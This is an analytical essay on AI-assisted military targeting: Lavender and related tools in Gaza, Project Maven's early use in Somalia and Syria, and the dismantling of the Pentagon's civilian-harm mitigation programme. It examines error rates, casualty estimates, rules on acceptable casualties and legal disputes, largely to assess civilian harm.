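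In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. It learns which features are shared by people the military already suspects of belonging to a militant group, then ranks everyone else by how closely they match. Nobody has established who in the rest of the population is a civilian, so the tool has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

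A book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 at the time, gives examples of features that might raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. In a war that displaced almost the entire population, civilians also changed phones and addresses often. The training data may have added to the problem. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The program would then learn to give high ratings to civilians who communicate like these employees and workers.

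### The error rate, the check and the threshold

The reported error rate of 10 percent comes from a test about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the sources said, the military let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were not affiliated with Hamas.

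This figure has bigger weaknesses than its sample size, since with 300 names chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than about three or four percentage points. The staff tested for affiliation with Hamas, but Hamas also runs a government, and an affiliated police officer or civil defence worker is normally a civilian. The test also applied only to the threshold in use that week. By B.'s account, most of the mistakes arose because a fighter had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and a check of names would miss that error if the name was right.

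The 20-second review time comes only from B., who described how he handled junior targets. He checked that the target was male, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women and a female voice suggested a mistake. This check could not identify a male target as a civilian. B. did it dozens of times a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

The Washington Post's sources gave a wider range, from three minutes to five hours per target. They said that a Lavender prediction had previously needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources but only one from the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any corroboration. One source said that at certain times the target's sex was the only thing checked. A twenty-second check was therefore probably common in some rooms during some weeks, but twenty seconds is not an average for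 the campaign.

Officers set the score at which a person became a target. No report gives the number, and it seems to have changed over time. B. said they were under constant pressure to bring more targets, and that on days when nobody's rating was high enough they "attacked at a lower threshold". When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the lists filled up with police officers and civil defence staff, consistent with the threshold example in the previous section.

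The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, they said that they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. They called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said that it is not a list of people whom forces may attack. They also said that analysts must independently verify that every target meets the legal definition.

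The military's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the talk of February 2023. The New York Times described Lavender as a database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's description, though officers told the newspaper that such databases were sometimes out of date. In November 2023 the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is about how carefully people checked the results. The military has described its directives for these checks, while the officers described what they did in practice.

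*The machine did it coldly* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), published in the Guardian, also reported the figure of 37,000. This is weaker corroboration than it appears because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The Washington Post is the better check because it did its own interviews.

### From a name to a house

A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people on a list and alerts an officer when one of those people enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm further technical details. Officers told +972 Magazine that homes were the first choice for strikes because the surveillance system could easily link each person to a house. The home-or-open-street calculation in the previous section is an argument against this choice.

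Junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

An alert could also be hours old when the bomb fell. In Abraham's edited version of *Lavender* (2024), a source describes a target who was at home at eight in the evening. The air force bombed the house at three in the morning, after the man had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's house when the target turned out not to be inside.

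The choice of weapon increased the danger to neighbours, because even an accurately dropped unguided bomb could kill them by bringing down the building. Three sources said the military used only unguided bombs against junior fighters, to save expensive ones. They said it did not strike a junior fighter who lived in a high-rise, because hitting a single floor required a costly precise bomb, but if his building had only a few floors, the military could destroy all of it. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 percent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. The IDF replied that the clear majority were guided, and that aircraft computers make unguided bombs precise too by calculating a release point.

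### Counting people by their phones

To estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger, planners needed to know how many people were in the building. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time working this out and recorded the number in the target's file. Sources told Abraham that software did most of this work after 7 October. The program took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently left. If half had left, a house with ten registered residents was counted as having five people in it. To save time, the military did not watch houses to check the figures.

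The data on departures came largely from phones. On 13 October the military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. A command centre in Beersheba followed the movement on a map of 620 blocks, coloured by the share of residents who had left each one. Officers told reporters that the military used the map to help decide what forces could do in an area and which weapons they could use. The New York Times found that the military's model relied on phone activity across broad areas, whereas in earlier campaigns the military had tracked particular buildings.

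The apartment building from the US example had a night estimate of 20 casualties. If planners assume that half the residents have left, the estimate falls to 10, and the strike passes a cut-off of 10. But suppose the neighbourhood has many such buildings, half of them empty and half still full. The estimate is then correct on average but wrong for every building, since each strike would cause either no casualties or 20. The cut-off approves all the strikes, although half of them would cause twice the permitted number of casualties. Someone who watched a building for an evening could tell whether it was empty or full.

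Families also moved in with one another. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside. He said there was no connection between who was in a house during the war and who was registered there before it. He also said the military knew about such errors but used the model because it was faster.

A soldier described to The Washington Post a second version of the method, which his unit used in a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connected to a nearby tower, then divided that number by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 percent or less, a green light came on and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

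This limits the proportion of residents still in a building but not the number of people at risk. A building with 40 residents can show green with 10 people inside, and one with 200 can show green with 50.

The soldier said that the formula did not account for children without phones, or for phones that were off or out of power. Human Rights Watch reports that Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, for about 2.3 million people, or 0.45 per person. If the program counted each phone as one person, a district that nobody had left would appear about 45 percent occupied. A district where 55 percent of the residents remained would appear about 25 percent occupied and turn green, even with every phone working. Many phones were not working because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and the territory's only power station had run out of fuel. The program may have corrected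 for some of this, but the soldier's description suggests that it did not.

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appears to be operational data of this type in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data included population figures, information on civilian movements and a running count of attacks for each of the 620 blocks. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, though the contents resemble those of the system that the press described.

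The IDF say they use various methods to reach the most accurate assessment possible in the circumstances. Two people told The Washington Post that the software also used drone footage, which could show some of the people the phone count missed, but not those indoors.

### Deaths recorded afterwards

The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. That was almost five times as many such strikes as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere in the world. The New York Times used the count, and Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reproduces it. The count fits a limit of 20, but it would also fit a lower limit combined with estimates that were far too low, because Airwars can't tell from the number killed how many deaths planners expected.

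According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families. This suggests that many were killed in their homes.

Strikes with very high death tolls continued after the rules tightened. On 13 July 2024, Israeli aircraft attacked a compound in al-Mawasi, an area of southern Gaza where displaced people were living. Airwars estimates that the attack killed 55 to 150 civilians and 2 to 12 fighters.

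The most detailed evidence on the civilian share of deaths across the whole war comes from a classified Israeli military intelligence database that +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained. +972's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, published in August 2025, reports that the database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or "probably dead" by May 2025, 7,330 of them with certainty. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If all the others were civilians, the civilian share was 83 percent, or 86 percent if only the certain cases are counted as fighters.

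That assumption is too strong, as the database's users said. It leaves out fighters the military killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. The total of 53,000 is also uncertain, and recent studies suggest it is much too low. If the uncounted dead were mostly civilians, the true civilian share could be higher than 83 percent.

Israeli officials gave very different figures. A military spokesman said in December 2023 that two civilians had died for every fighter, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in 2024 that the ratio was closer to one to one. For half of the dead in May 2025 to be fighters, about 17,600 would have to be fighters whom military intelligence had not identified by name, twice as many as it had identified. The highest figure in circulation is 23,000 dead fighters, which an Israeli research centre attributed to military sources.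 Even that figure would leave civilians at 57 percent of the ministry's total. Sources told +972 Magazine that the larger claims probably came from an older tally based on field commanders' reports. One battalion killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed.

The military's first reply did not dispute the database figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the military called the figures incorrect but did not explain why.

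A researcher at the Uppsala Conflict Data Programme, which tracks deaths in wars worldwide, said that since 1989 civilians had made up a larger share of the dead only in Srebrenica, Rwanda and the siege of Mariupol. The 83 percent figure covers all causes of death over 19 months, including ground fighting, so nobody can use it to isolate the effect of the 7 October order or of any program.

### The legal dispute

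The military's legal case starts from the rule that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. The IDF says its policy on this did not change during the war. It says commanders assess the expected harm and advantage of each strike individually, using the information available beforehand, and do not carry out a strike if the harm would be excessive. It told The New York Times that Hamas's use of human shields, its tunnels and the scale of its attack affected both the choice of targets and the precautions that were feasible. The law sets no number, so a limit of 20 is not unlawful in itself. The reported US cut-off for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was 30.

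The stronger objection rests on what officers told +972 Magazine: that the allowance of 20 civilian deaths applied to every suspected junior fighter, whatever his importance, and that nobody weighed the advantage of killing him against the harm. One officer said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". If that is accurate, the order replaced the legal test. Killing one easily replaced fighter brings a small advantage, and 20 civilian deaths would be excessive by almost any reading.

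The two accounts can both be true, since an order can require an individual assessment of each strike while the officers working under it treat any strike within the limit as acceptable. Records of strikes that officers rejected as excessive although they were within the limit would help show whether officers made those assessments, but none are public.

Some Israeli officials defended high casualties by pointing to the survival of the state. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* calls this a severe misapplication of the law, because the rule compares the harm from one attack with the advantage from that attack. The same point weakens overall casualty ratios as either a defence or an accusation, since a ratio of two to one could include many lawful strikes and many unlawful ones. JURIST itself cites an operation in March 2025 against four senior Hamas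 officials that killed 483 civilians. If it consisted of several attacks, a court would have to assess each separately.

On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft attacked the Jabalia refugee camp. The military said it aimed to kill Ibrahim Biari, a battalion commander, and to destroy tunnels. Airwars counted at least 126 civilians and between 12 and 24 fighters killed. *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) takes the military's statement at face value, which rules out a mistaken target or a stray bomb. The camp had over 110,000 registered refugees in 1.4 square kilometres, recent videos showed that many people had stayed, and the craters suggested 2,000-pound bombs. Planners must therefore have expected a very high toll.

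A military spokesman said the bombs fell between buildings, and that the buildings' collapse as the tunnels gave way could not be avoided. Lattimer answers that if destroying the tunnels was part of the military advantage, the foreseeable collapse was part of the harm. He adds that residents who ignored the call to move south were still civilians, and that Hamas's failure to protect them did not release Israel from its own duty.

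Lattimer also compares the strike with American practice against Islamic State, where an estimate of 14 or 15 civilian deaths required a call to the head of Central Command. The toll in Jabalia was about eight or nine times that. His conclusion that the two approaches differ by "several orders of magnitude" overstates his own evidence, and the older US cut-offs of 26 and 30 narrow the gap further. His evidence better supports his claim that Israel accepted several times as much harm as the US did in a campaign to which Israel had compared its own war. This shows that Israel was less restrictive than US policy, but doesn't establish that it broke the law, because the policy may be stricter than the law.

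Human Rights Watch accepts that the law does not forbid attacking fighters at home, provided that the attacker meets all the other requirements, including feasible precautions. The military could argue that it had no practical way to find thousands of junior fighters anywhere else. Even if that is true, the harm to their families still has to be proportionate. Human Rights Watch does object, however, that a suspicion score reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. The objection is strongest where officers acted on the score alone.

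### Separating the order from the software

The dates show that the software did not cause the high limit. The command raised the limit on 7 October and dropped the daily cap on 10 October, but officers reportedly received general permission to act on Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. Some of the deadliest decisions, such as those on Nofal and Biari, concerned well-known commanders who could be identified without software.

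B.'s recollection of the drop in the casualty limit to five is the closest evidence to a controlled comparison, because Lavender and the tracking programs stayed the same. He said the lower limit "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. This is one officer's memory of a short period, but it suggests that a strict limit could restrain the system even when targets were plentiful.

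The software mattered because it kept producing targets to strike under the order. Without it, the military would have used up its target bank in days and then had to wait for analysts to find more. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that every suspect lives with ten civilians who would be expected to die in a strike. With a limit of 5 civilian deaths per strike, no strike is allowed, whether the list has 100 suspects or 1,000. With a limit of 20, striking everyone on the list would be expected to kill 1,000 civilians if it has 100 suspects and 10,000 if it has 1,000. The software's share of those 10,000 deaths can't be separated from the limit's, because the longer list adds no deaths under the lower limit and 9,000 under the higher one.

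Lavender contributes more to civilian harm through the number of targets it generates than through its errors. If 90 percent of the suspects in the example are fighters, strikes on the wrong man account for 1.1 of the 10.1 civilian deaths expected per strike, and strikes on actual fighters account for the other 9.

There is evidence that the limits loosened in all five ways, but it is stronger for some than for others. The New York Times described in detail the orders that raised the casualty limit, delegated authority to mid-ranking officers and ended the daily cap, and the military confirmed that its approval rules had changed. Three separate press investigations found that planners relied on assumptions that lowered their casualty estimates, and the data on the evacuation website also suggest this. The claim that checks before a strike were removed depends most on anonymous testimony,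 and the military directly contradicts it.

The military also cut back its checks after strikes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to find out whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Sources told Abraham that the military dropped this procedure for junior fighters marked by software, to save time. After those strikes, the air force told officers that the building had been hit, and they moved on to the next target without knowing whom they had killed.

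## Project Maven in Somalia and Syria, 2017 to 2019

In December 2017 the US military sent Project Maven's first image-recognition software to Somalia, Iraq and Syria. Nine months earlier, President Trump had reportedly relaxed the rules for American air strikes in parts of Somalia. Civilian deaths in Somalia rose over the next two years. As in Gaza, looser rules and software could both have contributed, but the records from Somalia are much sparser.

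Most of what the public knows about the early software comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of *Project Maven* (2026). The project has a classified budget and has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, finds the book even-handed but says readers might wonder whether insiders sometimes gave Manson a curated view.

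### What the early software did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone video for people, vehicles and other objects. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. The software marked objects on the screen, so it belonged to the detection stage. A person still had to work out whether someone it marked was a fighter or a farmer. The later Maven Smart System combined these detections with many other kinds of intelligence.

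Project Maven's software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed US special forces, in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's reporting. Manson told Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers" and partly because one member knew a commander there. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

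The first version worked badly. It examined each video frame separately, so its markers flickered when it found an object in one frame but missed it in the next. It also marked far too much. The operators disconnected it, and Kraus quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". The project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work with the operators, and together they began to adjust the software. One decision was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinion began to shift during a live raid, when the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

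According to Kraus, more than half of the early detections were wrong. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, puts the first models' accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent, but does not say that these figures apply to Somalia. A false detection is usually harmless if an analyst sees that the object is a rock. The greater danger is that the software correctly detects a person or vehicle and someone then wrongly decides that the target is hostile.

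### The Barisha strike

That seems to have happened near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, in October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving through the village after a day at an olive press. Two of them were giving a lift home to the third, Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five.

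According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), most American surveillance was focused on the compound. The people watching had missed the workers' vehicle, but Maven's software detected it as it headed south. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

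The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated the attack, but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's part in the attack only in 2026, from Manson's book.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake came at the next stage, identification, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented it. The three men might have driven home if the software had missed the vehicle. But if the vehicle had been carrying fighters to the compound, detecting it could have saved American lives, like the detection in the bushes. The published account gives the order of events but does not establish how much the commander relied on the software.

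No casualty estimate for this attack is public, and it is not known whether anyone made one. The standard US method does not limit a commander's right to respond in self-defence, so a commander who feared for the raiding force could have acted without an estimate. Even a careful estimate would have left out the three men if the commander took them for enemies.

### The Somalia figures

Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after the software arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes the figure of 79 deaths from Shabibi's article. The table adds the number of deaths per strike and the size of each change.

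| Measure | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times or more |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, which a limit on each strike would not have prevented. The other 19 reflect the higher toll per strike.

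Deaths per strike rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. The average toll of those harmful strikes stayed about the same, at roughly 2.7 deaths in each of about nine strikes before December 2017 and roughly 2.6 in each of at least 31 afterwards.

This part of the increase could be due to chance. With so few strikes, a gap as wide as that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear about one time in four even if the true risk had stayed the same. The rise in deaths per strike also depends on how a single strike is dated. Amnesty International attributes five civilian deaths to an air strike near Illimey on 6 December 2017, the month the software arrived, and considers the strike most plausibly American. If Airwars also counts five deaths and places the strike in the later period, moving it to the earlier one would reduce the rise in deaths per strike from a factor of 1.3 to about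 1.05. The rise in the number of strikes is too large for either problem to explain.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and these figures support that conclusion. The software may still have prevented some deaths, since nobody knows what the toll would have been without it. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A member of the Maven team argued that ten civilians killed in a later US drone strike in Kabul, during the American withdrawal, would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Maven played no part in that strike. Software that spots children could stop such a strike, but the Somalia figures do not show that the early version did so.

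### Africa Command's count

US Africa Command, the headquarters for American operations on the continent, rejected outside counts of civilian deaths throughout this period. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, the command maintained in 2019 that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Amnesty had just reported 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes, based on witnesses, medical staff, satellite images and photographs. A defence official called Amnesty's conclusions incorrect. Africa Command said it had checked the allegations against surveillance footage and intercepted signals, and that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, pressed local people to make false claims.

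Soon afterwards, Africa Command admitted that a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 had killed two civilians, a woman and a child. It had originally announced that the strike killed five "terrorists". The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) compared the official total of two civilian deaths with Airwars' estimate of 71 to 139 since 2007. Researchers who reviewed Africa Command's procedures found that it had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya without interviewing any civilian witnesses. Its spokesman cited a lack of access to areas al-Shabaab held and said other methods were sufficient.

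Africa Command may also have counted some civilians as fighters. After a strike on 2 August 2018, it announced that it had killed four terrorists. In an internal file obtained by The Intercept (2019), staff had assessed only two of the four men as armed and had linked three of them to al-Shabaab on "circumstantial factors". Amnesty concluded that three of the men, a businessman and two well-diggers, were civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, said that any man of military age was a legitimate target if he was seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area the US considered supportive of the group. Africa Command disputed this but would not say what standard it used.

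If Bolduc is right, the same rule lowers both the civilian casualty estimate before the strike and the civilian count afterwards, because planners and staff leave these men out.

Airwars' own totals do not form one series. Its 2020 minimum of 71 deaths covered 13 years and counted only incidents that Africa Command had confirmed or that had two or more credible sources. Shabibi's two periods cover four years but add up to 104, so Airwars has either added cases since 2020 or included weaker ones. Attribution is also uncertain, because Kenya and Ethiopia have bombed Somalia too. A UN analysis quoted by News Sniffer, an archive of news articles, covered 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017. Only 14 had US support, and the UN blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) counted 329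 likely US strikes in Airwars' records, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. The other 84 may have been secret US strikes or strikes by other forces.

### The end of near certainty

Before March 2017, US forces could generally strike in Somalia only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. This standard was stricter than the proportionality rule. Unlike with a cut-off value, a commander could not relax it by asking for a higher number.

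In March 2017 The New York Times reported that Trump had signed a directive declaring parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the designation was to last at least 180 days. It lifted the near-certainty requirement. The White House would neither confirm nor deny this, but Bolduc told The Intercept that the standard of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". He said Africa Command then carried out strikes it would not have before. Bolduc left his post in June 2017, so the change he described came before the software.

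Strikes were also increasing before the software arrived. The official count was 14 in 2016, 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, after the declaration, or about 3.8 a month. In 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, there were 3.9 a month. If the 2017 pace after the declaration had continued, there would have been about 90 strikes in 2018 and 2019 together, compared with the official total of 110. The software could account for some of the extra 20 or so, but it probably had little to do with the initial surge.

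Shabibi's comparison obscures the change in rules because it splits the periods at December 2017. The earlier period combines about 15 months under the near-certainty rule with nine months after its removal, while the later period apparently falls entirely under the looser rules. Even if the software had no effect, the later period would have had more strikes, and probably a larger share that harmed civilians.

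Shabibi reports that the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more. Africa Command attributed the rise to its Somali partners getting better at gathering information on raids and using it to develop new targets. Reporting may have improved too. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records that in November 2017 Africa Command gave journalists a list of strikes it had not previously announced. If other early strikes are still missing, the real increase was smaller than it appears.

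The software may still have mattered more as it improved. One of its purposes was to find more targets, and each new detection was more likely to lead to a strike once the near-certainty rule was gone. If so, the effects of the order and the program would multiply, as they do in the Gaza example.

### What records of individual strikes would add

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Airwars records the date, place, type of strike and reported casualties, but not whether software helped find the target or how many deaths planners expected.

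With military records of each strike, investigators could compare strikes with and without the software under the same rules. They would need to know:

- whether the software or a person detected the target first
- which rules applied and who approved the strike
- what the casualty estimate was, and whom planners counted as civilians
- what an investigation with witnesses found afterwards

The declaration covered only parts of Somalia, so comparing strikes inside and outside those areas could help isolate the effect of the rules. The software's spread allows another comparison, because by Kraus's account it reached more than 60 sites in 2018, some of them presumably in places where the rules had not changed.

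Such comparisons could still mislead if commanders used the software mainly in difficult cases. Comparing harm per strike would also miss any strikes that happened only because the software had found a target, so it matters who detected the target first. Somalia alone also had too few strikes for a reliable comparison. Investigators would need about 460 strikes with the software and 460 without it to reliably detect a difference between 14 and 21 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, a total more than four times the 217 strikes that Airwars recorded there in those four years.

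The number of strikes has since grown. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes that year by 3 December. But in 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

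## The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme and its dismantling, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, four years after dropping the cut-off value, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan funded specialists to study the people living around a target, challenge doubtful identifications and investigate deaths after a strike. None of its 11 objectives set a limit on expected casualties. From early 2025, the new Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut most of the staff. That spring, US strikes in Yemen killed at least 153 civilians.

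Congress demanded a policy on civilian casualties in 2018. *Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, a legal commentary, notes that the Pentagon had started but not finished the work. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, gives the fullest account of what followed. The action plan contained 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025, and drew on nine studies of earlier failures.

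### Before a strike

Under one part of the plan, intelligence staff would describe the "civilian environment", meaning where people live, work and shelter, and commanders would use this when choosing targets. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes this as real-time mapping of the civilian presence. Such mapping could correct errors that planners make when they rely on an old census or a general evacuation order.

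Another part of the 2022 programme dealt with mistaken identity. Red teams, groups assigned to argue against a plan, would question whether a target was what the analysts believed. The Army reopened a school for red teams in August 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command, which runs many of the most sensitive raids, required training on cognitive bias before deployment. Central Command put red-team and civilian-environment analysts into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its earlier strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen.

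The plan did less to settle how certain an identification must be. It directed the Joint Staff to standardise the words for levels of certainty. The Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had spread a common vocabulary through its manuals, but had not set the level of confidence a commander needs for positive identification. Two commands could therefore still apply different standards to the same evidence. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had called only for the vocabulary.

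Earlier editions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contains any presumption that a person is a civilian. The July 2023 revision reversed this, and commanders must now presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are lawful targets. The new wording rules out treating a man as a fighter merely because nobody has shown that he is a civilian, a practice close to the one Donald Bolduc described in Somalia. But it does not specify how strong the information that someone is a lawful target has to be. The Pentagon's casualty report for 2025 still referred readers to the July 2023 edition.

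### After a strike

Each combatant command was to have a civilian harm assessment cell. Its staff collect reports of harm, match them to US operations and decide whether civilians "more likely than not" died. Nobody directly involved in a strike may assess it. The cell's findings are supposed to identify the causes of harm and help the force learn from it.

In 2021 the Inspector General found that Central Command's files on civilian casualties were too incomplete for it to draw proper lessons from them. The Army therefore began building a shared database for all commands, due on 1 October 2025.

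The Stimson Center's *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* found that nearly all of the 166 new posts had been filled. Most of these staff worked inside the commands. About 40 more, including contractors, worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near Washington, which trained the others and advised them during operations.

The programme was unfinished when the cuts began. In February 2025 the Inspector General judged most of the objectives "mostly complete" and the rest partly complete. The database was officially on schedule, but testers had found it unusable. No one knew how many lives the programme was saving. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, had recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set performance goals to measure the plan's effect, but the Pentagon refused. Current and former officials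 told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm in the following year, which is plausible but not based on any measurement.

### The cuts

The Daily Herald reports that the new administration issued a "Day 1" order for officials to submit plans to close the centre, although formal closure needs Congress's approval. In February 2025 the Army proposed scrapping the entire plan and the 2023 instruction that made it policy. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre, and in June it sent Congress a budget that removed most of the money for the posts.

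Hegseth also asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which would do most of the bombing, pressed to keep its full team and warned that cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification".

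The cuts went much further than the option most commanders had chosen. An official told The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) that Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one, while Defense One puts the starting number at 16. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) gives official figures for the centre. (The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

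| Part of the programme | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 | Department of War |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | The Intercept |

The two figures for Central Command may count different things, such as authorised posts and filled posts. The command had said it needed at least nine staff to function, so one person was far too few on either count. The Pentagon describes the loss at the centre as about two thirds, but a fall from 40 to 9 is more than three quarters.

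The Army stopped paying for the red-team instructors and for the shared records database, which had not yet been delivered. The database never opened, and the commands kept whatever separate records they had. Some press accounts say the Pentagon scrapped a records database, which wrongly suggests that it closed an existing archive.

By April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a formal decision on the programme. The 2023 instruction, which required every command to have an assessment cell during a conflict, remained in force, but few people were left to carry it out.

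Approval rules loosened as well, though the evidence is thinner and comes partly from interviews. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks for the United States' Use* (2026) confirms that on 30 January 2025 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules for direct action against terrorist targets with the rules from his first term. More than a dozen current and former national security officials told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

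### Reasons and objections

According to officials quoted by Defense One, Hegseth thought the focus on civilians was "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later told generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary said the programme duplicated other work. In its report on the centre, the Department of War attributes the cuts to a realignment of priorities and resources.

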